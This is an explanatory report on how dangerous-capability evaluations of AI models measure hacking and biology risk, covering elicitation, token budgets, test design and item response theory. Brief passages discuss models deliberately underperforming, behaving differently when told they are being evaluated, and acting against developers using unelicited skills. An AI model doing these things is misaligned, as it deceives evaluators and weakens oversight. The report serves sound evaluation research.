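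Expectations about reporting have since become more specific. In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* recommended that evaluators state which claim a test is meant to support and describe the model's tools, supporting software and computing budget. It also recommended that they report how many results were affected by refusals and check for tasks that were impossible because of a missing file or an unfair scoring rule. These recommendations are for outside evaluators and do not establish that companies' own reports now meet the same standard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that some organisations disclose the limits they place on a model during testing, but that the practice is not yet consistent.

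How scores relate to acceptable risk has remained less clear than the test conditions. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A detailed account of a test is useful, but readers cannot tell from it whether the model passed unless someone has defined what counts as a pass.

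### Trying as hard as an attacker would

How much effort evaluators should put into elicitation depends on the attacker they have in mind. Goemans and colleagues consider limited effort sufficient if the attacker has few skills, but they want evaluators to use the best known methods if the attacker is sophisticated. These methods include better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model plan and act over many steps, and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Evaluators should keep improving the set-up on a separate group of practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little gain.

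Even a thorough elicitation effort can fall behind the methods available to attackers. Evaluators can watch public leaderboards and developer forums for better methods, but people who find an improvement may keep it to themselves. A government might have a private collection of software flaws and use it to fine-tune a model more effectively than the evaluators could. Goemans and colleagues address both problems with conservative thresholds, set low enough that a model scoring below them would not become dangerous if an attacker's methods were moderately better. They treat deliberate underperformance by the model as a separate way for elicitation to fail.

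The improvement is sometimes large. Barnett and Thiergart describe CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflow flaws, a common type of memory error. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The original result therefore understated what the model could do on those tasks. The tasks were still only proxies for real attacks, so the higher scores did not show that GPT-4 Turbo could attack well-defended systems.

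Supporting software can affect performance on long tasks even with much newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on mock networks when the software used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of earlier work as an attempt gets longer. Evaluators who left out compaction would have underestimated the model.

### What a larger budget reveals

Elicitation also includes the computing budget, which evaluators usually count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A low limit keeps tests cheap but may stop a model before it finishes. OpenAI cites an AISI evaluation on a cyber range, a mock network for practising attacks. In that evaluation, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget.

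McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied the same effect across seven sets of tasks. They gave models larger budgets, summarised earlier work when it became too long, and allowed repeated answers. In the five sets outside cybersecurity, six models made ten attempts at each task, and in half of these the model learned whether each answer was correct. The table compares budgets typical of published evaluations with the study's larger ones. The last column divides the gain by the size of the budget increase, assuming that each tenfold increase has the same effect.

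| Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (percentage points) | Approximate gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
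| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget rose by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench scores barely changed when the budget rose more than 600-fold. Evaluators therefore cannot apply one general correction to scores from small budgets. The average gains also hide large differences between models. The gain on FrontierMath, which had only 12 tasks in this study, had a spread of 11 points either way.

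Cybersecurity is one of the areas where token budgets matter most. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI reported that in related tests it ran with the company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates on AISI's tasks rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens that reaches 30% at 50 million. With even growth per doubling, that model would pass a 25% threshold at about 26 million tokens, but evaluators who stopped at 2 million would find it far below the threshold.

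A token budget can also be too small for a model to succeed. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If evaluators gave a model 10 million tokens per attempt on this range, they would probably record only failures, even if the model could finish with more tokens. The test would have almost no sensitivity, and going from 50 failures to 5,000 would tighten the bound on the success rate at 10 million tokens but not at 50 million.

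Evaluators with a fixed number of tokens must choose between more attempts and longer ones. With 500 million tokens, they could run 50 attempts of 10 million each, and if all 50 failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 5.8%. They could instead run ten attempts of 50 million each, and if all ten failed, the bound would be 26%. The first bound is tighter, but it applies to attempts that may have been too short for the model to finish. More short attempts are also a poor substitute for a long one in this kind of exercise. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer tasks and least on tasks where a model works in an environment that changes as it acts, such as a computer network.

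Repeated attempts are sometimes affordable. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, so 50 attempts would cost about $500. The expense grows when evaluators need many tasks and thousands of attempts. AISI also found that the tokens needed rise with the time a task takes a skilled person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week-long task. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these may include the most worrying attacks.

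A curve that flattens at a low score is better evidence of inability than a low score alone. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving within the tested budget, and McFadyen and colleagues suggest it had reached the limit of its ability. Claude Mythos Preview also levelled off, but at a high score. But a plateau may come from the test, for instance because the software handles long histories badly, so McFadyen and colleagues treat weak gains as a property of their set-up. They used simple, general methods and regard their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

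Extra computation seems to help most where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and less where feedback is missing or slow. This suggests that a limited computing budget casts more doubt on null results in hacking than in laboratory advice, where a model cannot see whether a culture has grown. The HealthBench results fit this idea, but they come from ordinary medical conversations, and none of these studies tested work on biological weapons.

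### A ceiling on ability or a bound for one attacker

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like Naptime that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. After a model fails a test, someone may still find a better prompt, write better software or train the model further, and there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has brought out its best performance. They regard this as a fundamental limit on any method that judges a model by its observed behaviour, one that more thorough testing cannot remove.

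OpenAI takes a similar position. Its Preparedness Framework treats any one-time elicitation effort as a lower bound, and OpenAI now recommends that evaluators describe a result as "only a lower-bound estimate" when they have pushed elicitation as far as is feasible and performance is still improving. On this view, the cyber range score at 100 million tokens measures how well the model did with that set-up and budget, not how well it could do with a billion tokens.

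The best reply is that a decision about release rarely requires an upper limit on everything a model could ever do. A developer concerned about misuse needs to know what particular attackers could get from the model with the access and money they have. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. They say that evaluators could use evaluations to assess the risk of misuse if they could reliably find and elicit more of a model's abilities than attackers can, because an ability that no attacker can elicit does no harm through misuse.

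The developer has to state the bound precisely for it to be useful. For the example network, the developer might claim that a small criminal group with $10,000, access only through the company's website and only methods that are now public has less than a 5% chance of getting through. A curve that is still rising at 100 million tokens does not refute this claim if the group could afford only 10 million per attempt and the evaluators tested well beyond that. A rising curve is a serious problem for a claim about the model's ceiling, but less so for a claim about an attacker whose budget lies within the tested range.

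A claim that a model lacks a capability has to cover the attacker's whole budget, since a low success rate may be enough for someone who can retry. Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that as the budget for each attempt rises, this cost first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because models use tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who knew this would choose a budget per attempt near the one with the lowest cost per success, so evaluators should look for that budget too.

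Even with perfect elicitation, it is expensive to rule out that a model failed by chance. At $10 an attempt, someone with $10,000 can make 1,000 independent attempts. To show through failures alone that the chance of at least one success in those 1,000 attempts is below 5%, evaluators would need about 58,400 failures, at a cost of $584,000. A developer might be able to pay this for one exercise but not for every task and every kind of attacker. In practice, it would have to rely on other evidence, such as how far the model got before it failed.

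A safety margin is meant to cover what evaluators do not know about attackers' methods. Stelling and colleagues also say that thresholds should include margins, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. But it is hard to know how large a margin should be. Naptime raised a success rate 14-fold at the first attempt, so a threshold set at twice or even ten times the original score would have been too low. That case may be unusually bad, since the original set-up left much room for improvement. A developer that had already used the best known methods could reasonably expect smaller gains later, though it could not be sure.

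Margins also shrink over time. AISI points out that larger token budgets become easier to afford as the cost per token falls. If the price halved every year, an attacker with the same money could buy ten times as many tokens after just over three years. A company that still controls access to the model can test it again and add safeguards, but it cannot do so once the weights are public.

Barnett and Thiergart give further reasons why the relative bound is hard to establish. Evaluators who can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training may have an advantage over attackers if the public can use only a monitored service. That advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, so the safety case depends partly on the company's computer security. Amateurs would probably not match the evaluators, but a state might, and what states can do is often secret. If the model does not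 greatly exceed human ability, a state may have little reason to make the effort, because its own specialists could carry out the attack. This is less reassuring if the model makes attacks much cheaper or allows many more of them.

They judged that the evaluations of 2024 did not meet these conditions. Later work on budgets partly supports that view, since AISI found that the typical budgets in cybersecurity tests had been too low for recent models. The same work shows that evaluators who know about the problem can correct part of it at moderate cost.

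The reply fails when the concern is that a model may act against its developer's wishes. Such a model doesn't depend on a human attacker to draw out its abilities, so it may use skills that nobody has managed to elicit. Evaluators would need to get close to the limit of its capabilities, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to justify a claim that evaluators have done so. A developer can therefore have a reasonable argument that a model is incapable of harm when amateur hackers use it, but no comparable argument for when the same model acts on its own.

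### "Cannot rule out" as a third verdict

These problems leave three possible verdicts on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If the lower bound on its capability is above the threshold, it has. If a credible upper bound, including a safety margin, is below the threshold, it has not. If the threshold lies between the two bounds, the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached it. This third verdict neither shows that the capability is absent nor indicates its extent, because a model just under the threshold and a model far above it could both receive it.

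A company's next step depends on where its rules place the burden of proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections, which were meant to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to guard the model's weights against theft. Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether the model needed them.

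Anthropic made the change because of a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it had concluded did not need the protections. According to Anthropic, Opus 4 performed clearly better on key evaluations, so the company could no longer rule out the need for them. It did conclude that Opus 4 was not capable enough to need the next level of safeguards above ASL-3. It also said that it might remove or adjust the new protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

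OpenAI's cybersecurity assessments show a similar change between two models. *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but below OpenAI's High threshold. For GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, OpenAI applied its High-capability safeguards in cybersecurity for the first time. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but was taking precautions because it could not rule that out.

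A company that takes a precaution of this kind does not have to show that its elicitation matched an attacker's, which is the weakest part of an inability argument. But Anthropic acknowledged that its protections might occasionally block legitimate questions, and strict security slows down a company's own work. Companies also need some standard of plausibility for saying that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability, because if evaluations can never set an absolute upper bound, they could say this of almost any model. In practice, the companies said it when results were strong or much better than those of an earlier model, so they were still judging how far the model was from the threshold.

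The stakes were higher with Astra because the threshold in question was Critical, whereas OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI, unable to rule out Critical capability in Astra, had expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Until OpenAI settled on Critical at the start of September, "cannot rule out" would have been accurate whether Astra was slightly below the Critical level or well beyond it.

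## What a test needs before its results can be read as an amount

To place a model like Astra above or below a threshold, evaluators have to measure its capability as well as detect it. Chemists set different requirements for detecting a substance and for measuring its amount, and their standards give a fair idea of what a test needs before it can measure capability.

### Detecting and quantifying

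The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) sets out how drug companies should check their laboratory methods. It defines the detection limit as the lowest amount of a substance that a method can detect, though not necessarily measure. The quantitation limit is the lowest amount that the method can measure with suitable precision and accuracy. Where an instrument's reading rises in a straight line with the amount, laboratories can estimate the two limits as

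detection limit = 3.3σ/S and quantitation limit = 10σ/S,

where σ is the random variation in the reading (its standard deviation) and S is how much the reading rises per unit of the substance. Suppose the reading varies by 2 points and each microgram of an impurity adds 4 points. The detection limit is then 1.65 micrograms and the quantitation limit is 5. A chemist who finds about 2 micrograms can report that the impurity is there, but the random error is a quarter of the amount.

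The two kinds of test also need different evidence. For a limit test, which checks only whether an impurity exceeds a set amount, a laboratory normally shows that the method responds to the right substance and establishes the method's detection limit. For a quantitative test, the laboratory must also establish how readings relate to known amounts and show that results are accurate and precise across the range it will report. Some methods have an S-shaped response, in which the reading barely changes at low concentrations, then climbs, then levels off. A reading on the upper plateau shows that a lot of the substance is present, but not how much.

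For AI tests, these requirements amount to three conditions. The result must change steadily in one direction as the capability grows. Evaluators must know how the result relates to the capability, so that they can work back from a result to an amount. The capability must also lie between the test's floor, where models fail almost everything, and its ceiling, where they pass almost everything. A test can detect a capability without meeting any of these conditions, since one genuine success is enough. Meeting them is harder for evaluators than for chemists, because evaluators can't prepare a model with a known amount of hacking ability the way chemists can add a weighed amount of an impurity to a sample and check the instrument's reading.

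### Estimating an amount from yes-or-no results

A test that returns only yes or no may still meet the conditions. The best case for this comes from ecology, where Royle and Nichols (2003), in *Estimating Abundance from Repeated Presence–Absence Data or Point Counts*, showed how to estimate the number of animals at a site without counting them. Surveyors visit each site several times and record only whether they noticed the species. If a site has N animals, and the surveyor has the same independent chance r of noticing each one, the chance of noticing at least one on a visit is

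p = 1 − (1 − r)^N.

With r = 0.1, a surveyor would notice a single animal on 10% of visits, a group of 10 on about 65% and a group of 20 on about 88%. The share of visits with a sighting therefore depends on how many animals there are. A surveyor who knew r could solve the equation for N. Seven sightings in 11 visits would give an estimate of 9.6 animals, and eight would give 12.3, so 11 visits to one site produce only a rough estimate.

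Usually nobody knows r. A 65% chance of a sighting could also come from five animals, each noticed 19% of the time, or from one animal noticed 65% of the time. Royle and Nichols separate these cases by comparing many sites. They assume that animals settle at random, so that the number per site follows a Poisson distribution. They then find the values of r and the average N that best fit the variation in sightings between sites. They applied this to bird records from 50 stops on a survey route in New Hampshire, each visited 11 times by one observer. For the wood thrush they estimated 2.2 birds per stop, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 3.0, and a 23% chance of noticing each bird.

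An AI test could in principle work the same way. Suppose a model knows several independent ways into the mock network and has a 10% chance of hitting on each one in any attempt. A model that knew one way would succeed in 10% of attempts, and a model that knew ten would succeed in 65%. The success rate would then measure how many ways the model knows, although each attempt gives only a pass or a fail. A null result of 50 straight failures would make it very unlikely that the model knew even one way.

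The bird records also show how much such an estimate depends on its assumptions. When Royle and Nichols replaced the Poisson distribution with one that allows numbers to vary more between sites, the same records gave an estimate of 29.7 wood thrushes per stop instead of 2.2. For the other four species, the records put no upper limit on the average. Royle and Nichols distrusted the larger figure because nobody hears 30 wood thrushes from one roadside stop. Evaluators have no such background knowledge about how many ways a model could plausibly break into a network. The statistician Ridout warns in *Estimating abundance from occupancy data* that the method's results may be sensitive to assumptions that are difficult or impossible to check.

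The method also has a ceiling. With r = 0.1, a surveyor would notice a group of 50 on 99.5% of visits and a group of 100 on 99.997%, a difference too small to detect in any realistic number of visits.

### When each animal is harder to notice in a larger group

All of this requires that r not depend on N. Royle and Nichols let the chance of noticing an animal change with the date but not with the number of animals. The last two columns of the table are hypothetical variations on their formula, in which animals become harder to notice as the group grows.

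| Animals at the site (N) | Chance of a sighting if r = 0.1 | If r = 1/N | If r = 1/N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 65% | 9.6% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.1% |

If r = 1/N, the chance of a sighting stays near 63% for all but the smallest groups. The survey would reliably detect the species, since five visits would miss it less than 1% of the time. But it would be useless for estimating the number of animals, because further visits would only establish the 63% more precisely.

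If r = 1/N², the chance of a sighting falls steadily as the group grows, so a surveyor who knew this could still work back from a 1% sighting rate to 100 animals. A surveyor who assumed that r was fixed at 0.1 would estimate one animal at the site with 10 and a tenth of an animal at the site with 100, which in practice means an empty site. The chance of fifty visits without a sighting would be under 1% at the site with 10 animals and 61% at the site with 100.

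In a capability test, detection could weaken in this way if there were fewer suitable tasks at higher levels. A formal model can represent this with a detection rate that varies with the level. Evaluators cannot tell which column applies to their test by repeating it on one AI model. They need to run it on models whose levels they have established by some other means.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

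Royle and Nichols's method treats every visit to a site as equally likely to produce a sighting. AI evaluations usually contain tasks of different difficulty, and a method from educational testing, called item response theory, makes use of the differences. It places the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of each question, or item, on the same scale. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied a common version of it to 192 language models. The chance that a model passes an item follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

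P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve rises. When ability equals difficulty, the model passes half the time. With a = 1, a model passes 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, and 98% when it is four units above.

How much a result reveals about ability depends on where the model is on this curve. Statisticians measure this by the item's information, which here is a²P(1 − P). With a = 1, it peaks at 0.25, where the model is as likely to pass as to fail. If the item is four units too hard, P is 1.8% and the information is 0.018 × 0.982, or about 0.0177. An item four units too easy has the same information, because P is then 98.2%. Either item gives about one fourteenth as much information as a well-matched item, because the evaluators could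 predict the result almost every time.

Information adds up over independent tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Fifty well-matched tasks give a standard error of 0.28 units, compared with 1.06 for fifty tasks that are four units too hard. Evaluators would need about 700 of the harder tasks to match the precision of the 50 well-matched ones.

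Multiple-choice questions are worse at the floor because a model that knows nothing can still guess. For four-option questions, the framework *FUSE* uses a version of the curve that levels off at 25% instead of zero. By its formula, a question four units too hard for the model carries only about 1/166 as much information as one whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

Fifty straight failures put an upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate. If the tasks are equally difficult and a = 1, this means the model's ability is at least 2.8 units below the tasks' difficulty. There is no lower bound on ability, because every lower ability fits the result even better, and the best-fitting estimate is minus infinity. Extending the run to 299 failures moves the upper bound on ability to 4.6 units below the tasks' difficulty, but there is still no lower bound.

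Some tasks, like some models, can be too extreme for a test to place on its scale. Evaluators usually estimate an item's difficulty from the share of models that pass it, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that this estimate goes towards infinity when an item is far too hard or too easy. They dropped items on which all their models did the same. *FUSE* keeps questions that its 12 models answered no better than chance, but it has to assign them an arbitrary highest difficulty. This is awkward for dangerous-capability evaluations, where the tasks beyond all current models are the most important to place. Evaluators would have to place them using other evidence, such as how human experts perform.

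Existing question sets often have few items that help measure a given model's ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) examined several, including WMDP-Bio, a set of questions related to hazardous biology. For a model of median ability, the vast majority of WMDP-Bio's items carried little information, and most of the information came from a few items that sharply separate stronger models from weaker ones. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that many items gave almost no information, especially about the weakest and strongest models. Some of this loss came from treating the estimated difficulties as exact, and allowing for their uncertainty largely removed it.

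### Why an easy test settles little when a model passes it

In an August 2024 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Righetti described a related problem with biology tests. A model that answers hard virology questions may still be unable to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, and one that can troubleshoot may still be unable to guide a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. If a model can guide beginners through laboratory exercises, critics can reply that the exercises used a harmless virus, that most terrorists have no proper laboratory, or that the biology is only one obstacle. Righetti concluded that a model that fails such a test is probably safe, but one that passes is not clearly dangerous.

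A model's score may understate its ability if the test doesn't elicit its best performance. Righetti cites a test by the research organisation FutureHouse in which models troubleshot procedures much worse than PhD-level researchers, but he notes that only the researchers could use tools.

Item response theory explains why the results are so lopsided. Suppose a test has 50 equally difficult tasks with a = 1, and a model becomes dangerous four units above the tasks' difficulty. A model that fails every task is at least 2.8 units below that difficulty, and so at least 6.8 units below the danger level. A model that passes every task is at least 2.8 units above the tasks' difficulty, with no upper bound. It could be slightly short of the danger level or far beyond it, so the developer cannot rule out danger.

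Developers have good reason to choose a test like this when they want to rule a capability out. An inability argument needs tasks that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass, and developers hope their own model will fail nearly all of them. In the example, a model at the danger level would pass about 49 of the 50 tasks, and a model four units below the tasks would pass about one. The test separates the two extremely well, but it is a poor guide to how capable either model is, because both are at the flat ends of the curve, where each task gives one fourteenth of the information it would give about a well-matched model. Sharper tasks increase this difference. Compared with a task with a = 1, a task with a = 3 gives nine times the information about a well-matched model, but only about a fifth as much about a model two units away.

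A fixed test also goes quickly from too hard to too easy as models improve. Righetti cites a set of 101 AISI microbiology questions on which accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. If the questions were equally difficult, with a = 1 and no guessing, this was a gain of about 3.3 units. A second gain of the same size would raise accuracy to 98%, and a third to 99.9%, which is hard to distinguish from 98% with only 101 questions.

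Companies respond by writing harder tests. These can detect differences again, but unless the old and new tests share a scale, evaluators cannot tell how much a model has changed when its score goes from 60% on the old test to 20% on the new one. *FUSE* describes a plan to keep some of its old questions as fixed points whenever the rest are replaced, but reports trying this only on synthetic data.

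Righetti proposed starting from a test that would justify costly action and working backwards. He imagined a large randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months. Such a trial would test for ability near the danger level instead of well below it, so a pass would be much harder to dismiss. Righetti admitted that people could still disagree about whether a success rate of 5% or 50% should count as alarming.

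A trial of this kind has a ceiling and a floor. If 95% of the internet group made the virus, the AI could raise the success rate by at most five percentage points. If nobody in either group finished, the measured uplift would be zero even if the AI had brought its users much closer to finishing.

### A graded set of tasks

One reader of Righetti's post suggested several levels of test for different levels of danger. In item response theory, this means spreading the tasks along the difficulty scale. The table compares 50 tasks of equal difficulty with 50 tasks split evenly across five difficulty levels, which are two units apart and centred on the difficulty of the first set. Every task has a discrimination (a) of 1.

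| Model's distance from the middle of the scale | Standard error, 50 equal tasks | Standard error, 50 graded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 2 units above or below | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 4 units above or below | 1.06 | 0.52 |

The tasks of equal difficulty are better for measuring a model in the middle of the range, but evaluators rarely know beforehand that a model will be there. The precision of the graded set is nearly the same across the whole range.

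A test with graded difficulty can also support a claim that a model is below a threshold. Suppose that the hardest of five levels represents dangerous ability, and that a model passes 9, 5, 1, 0 and 0 of the ten tasks at each level, from easiest to hardest. Its estimated ability is about two units below the middle of the scale, with a 95% interval from roughly 2.9 to 1.1 units below. Even the top of that interval is about five units short of the danger level. If all fifty tasks had been at the hardest level and the model had failed every one, the results would show only that it was at least 2.8 units short, and would give no estimate of its ability.

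The graded result is stronger because successes on easy tasks fix the model's place on the curve, which then predicts how it would do on the hard ones, but that prediction is an assumption. On their own, ten failures at the hardest level leave an upper bound of 26% on the success rate there. A model that was weak at ordinary hacking but unusually good at one dangerous technique could get the same result. For a high-stakes decision, it would be sensible to use the easier levels to estimate ability and still put extra attempts into the hardest one.

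Evaluators can use fewer attempts if they choose each task based on earlier results, moving to easier tasks after failures and harder ones after successes. For several benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items chosen this way could reproduce a model's score on the full set, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. Those benchmarks mostly measure whether models refuse requests or answer truthfully, and each has at least 200 items. A developer with a handful of mock networks has much less choice. But the same approach would have helped in the mock network example, because evaluators could have used the other 40 attempts on easier networks if a model had failed the first ten.

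Evaluators can also use the pattern of results to check the scale. A model that fails easy tasks and passes hard ones does not fit the curve, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on some. Using the pattern of answers alone, they caught at least 80% of the cases in which a model changed its behaviour on only some items, while also flagging 10% of normal models. To detect a change on every item, they needed an earlier estimate of the model's ability for comparison.

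One scale may also not be enough. Across the eight benchmarks in the same study, a single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between models, and three together explained 77%. Hacking could similarly divide into separate abilities, such as finding flaws and moving through a network undetected. Evaluators would then need a graded set of tasks for each ability, and would need to judge which combination is dangerous.

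Even a well-made scale gives an amount only relative to other models and tasks. *FUSE* sets its zero at the average of the models it tested, so a score of 2 does not mean twice as much knowledge as a score of 1. The chosen statistical model also defines what ability means. *Position* (2025) points out that two systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if the items they get wrong differ in discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates stronger systems from weaker ones.

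What a score measures depends on the questions. In *FUSE*, GPT-5.5 scored 5.3 units higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo in chemistry, which is a large difference. But only 304 of the framework's 3,773 questions on biology and chemistry concern specific hazards. The rest test the science that someone would need first, so the full scale mainly measures general scientific knowledge. When its developers scored the 12 models on the 304 questions alone, the ranking stayed much the same, although accuracy fell by 3.8 points on average and a different model came out narrowly ahead. To turn 5.3 units into an amount of danger, evaluators would still need to know how much closer each unit brings someone to making a weapon.

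## A model of estimating danger when tests thin out at high levels

A graded set of tasks measures ability evenly only if evaluators have enough tasks at every level. They are likely to have the fewest at the top, where tests take longest to design and cost the most to run. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model how this shortage affects estimates of how dangerous an AI system is. Their work is theoretical and its numbers are only illustrative, but it is useful because it calculates separately how often sparse testing misses a threshold and how far it underestimates a system's danger.

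### The estimate and its distribution

The theory puts danger on a single scale, y, which measures extent in the sense of level. For hacking, a website with a well-known flaw might be near the bottom, the mock company network in the middle, and a well-defended system with no known flaws near the top. An AI system has a true level, y_t, that evaluators cannot see. They run tests along the whole scale, and their estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which the system passes a test. A system never passes a test above its true level, but it may fail tests below it, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. A null result means ŷ = 0.

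How often a system passes the tests within its reach depends on the sensitivity rate, r(y), the rate of detection per level. At a rate of 2, a system has an 86% chance of passing at least one test within a range of one level. At 0.5 the chance is 39%, and at 0.1 it is about 10%. One exercise per level with a sensitivity of 70%, as in the earlier mock-network example, is equivalent to a rate of 1.2.

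The estimate is at or below some value ŷ only if the system passes nothing between ŷ and its true level. To find the chance of that, divide the interval into narrow strips of width Δ. In the strip at level u, the system passes a test with probability r(u)Δ and passes nothing with probability 1 − r(u)Δ. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that it passes nothing in any strip. For small Δ, 1 − r(u)Δ is almost equal to e^(−r(u)Δ), so the product becomes e raised to minus the sum of all the r(u)Δ. As the strips get narrower, the sum turns into an integral:

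F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), where the integral runs from ŷ to y_t.

F(ŷ) is the probability that the estimate is ŷ or lower. Bova and colleagues derive F(ŷ) slightly differently. The estimate is exactly y when the system passes at y and nowhere above it, so the density of the estimate is f(y) = r(y)F(y). Dividing by F(y) gives d ln F/dy = r(y), and integrating from ŷ up to y_t, where F is 1, gives the same formula.

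If the rate is constant, the integral is the rate times the distance. With a rate of 0.5 and a true level of 10, the chance that the estimate is 5 or lower is e^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%.

### Bias, missed thresholds and lag

Bova and colleagues judge a set of tests by three results. One is the bias, which is the average estimate minus the true level. They describe it as positive and say that false positives could make it negative, but their formula gives the opposite signs. The estimate never exceeds the true level, so the bias is negative, and false positives would raise it. Here, "shortfall" means how far the average estimate falls below the true level. With a constant rate r, the shortfall is (1 − e^(−r × y_t))/r, which soon settles near 1/r as the true level rises.

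The chance of missing a threshold y* is F(y*), the probability that the estimate is no higher than the threshold when the true level is above it. The lag is the time from when a system crosses the threshold to when the tests show it. In the examples, the true level rises by one per time step, so with a lag of 1.5, the system is 1.5 levels past the threshold when evaluators find out. The average lag excludes cases in which they never find out.

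The examples use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. The paper describes the better tests as having four times the rate of the weaker ones, and rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce its reported results. The table gives values calculated from the formula with those rates. The chance of a miss is the chance that, when the system reaches level 10, the tests have still not shown that it has crossed the threshold.

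| Sensitivity rate | Chance of missing the threshold | Average lag when detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | about 1.5 |
| 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 1.3 |
| 0.1, then 2 above level 6 | 0.03% | 1.4 |
| 0.1, then 0.5 above level 6 | 12% | 2.2 |

Weak tests do fairly well if they cover the whole scale. At a constant rate of 0.5, a system that keeps improving through the five levels above the threshold fails to pass any test there only 8% of the time. If the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests, most of the chance to detect the crossing is between levels 5 and 6. Tests with a rate of 2 in that range usually detect it, but tests with a rate of 0.5 miss it about 40% of the time.

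The average lag for the weaker tests falls from about 1.5 to 1.3 when the high-level tests disappear, because many detections that would have come late no longer happen and the average leaves them out. The drop is therefore not an improvement, and a short lag has to be interpreted together with the chance of a miss.

The last two rows reverse the arrangement, so that testing is thin up to level 6 and better above it. Evaluators rarely miss the crossing entirely, but they detect it later. They also get little warning, because a system exactly at the threshold would get an average estimate of only 1.1.

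Moving the threshold matters as much as changing the tests. When Bova and colleagues set the threshold above the point where testing drops off, the chance of a miss rose past 80% for both sets of tests. A threshold of 8 would produce this result, since the total rate between 8 and 10 is only 0.2. A developer that sets a high threshold and tests mainly below it has almost no way to find out that a system has crossed it.

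### Why testing might thin out

These examples assume that the rate falls, and Bova and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Competing companies want to release systems early, which leaves less time to build and run tests. A rapid jump in capability can carry a system past the levels for which tests exist, and hard tests may take longer to design. In one simulation, investment in new tests starts high and then falls under competitive pressure. The early investment keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but a large shortfall appears just past the threshold. Evaluators could easily mistake their good record up to that point for evidence that their tests still work.

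The simulation does not establish how fast investment falls in practice, because the course of investment is an assumption of the model. It does show that accuracy at low levels is poor evidence of accuracy at high levels, since each depends on a different group of tests.

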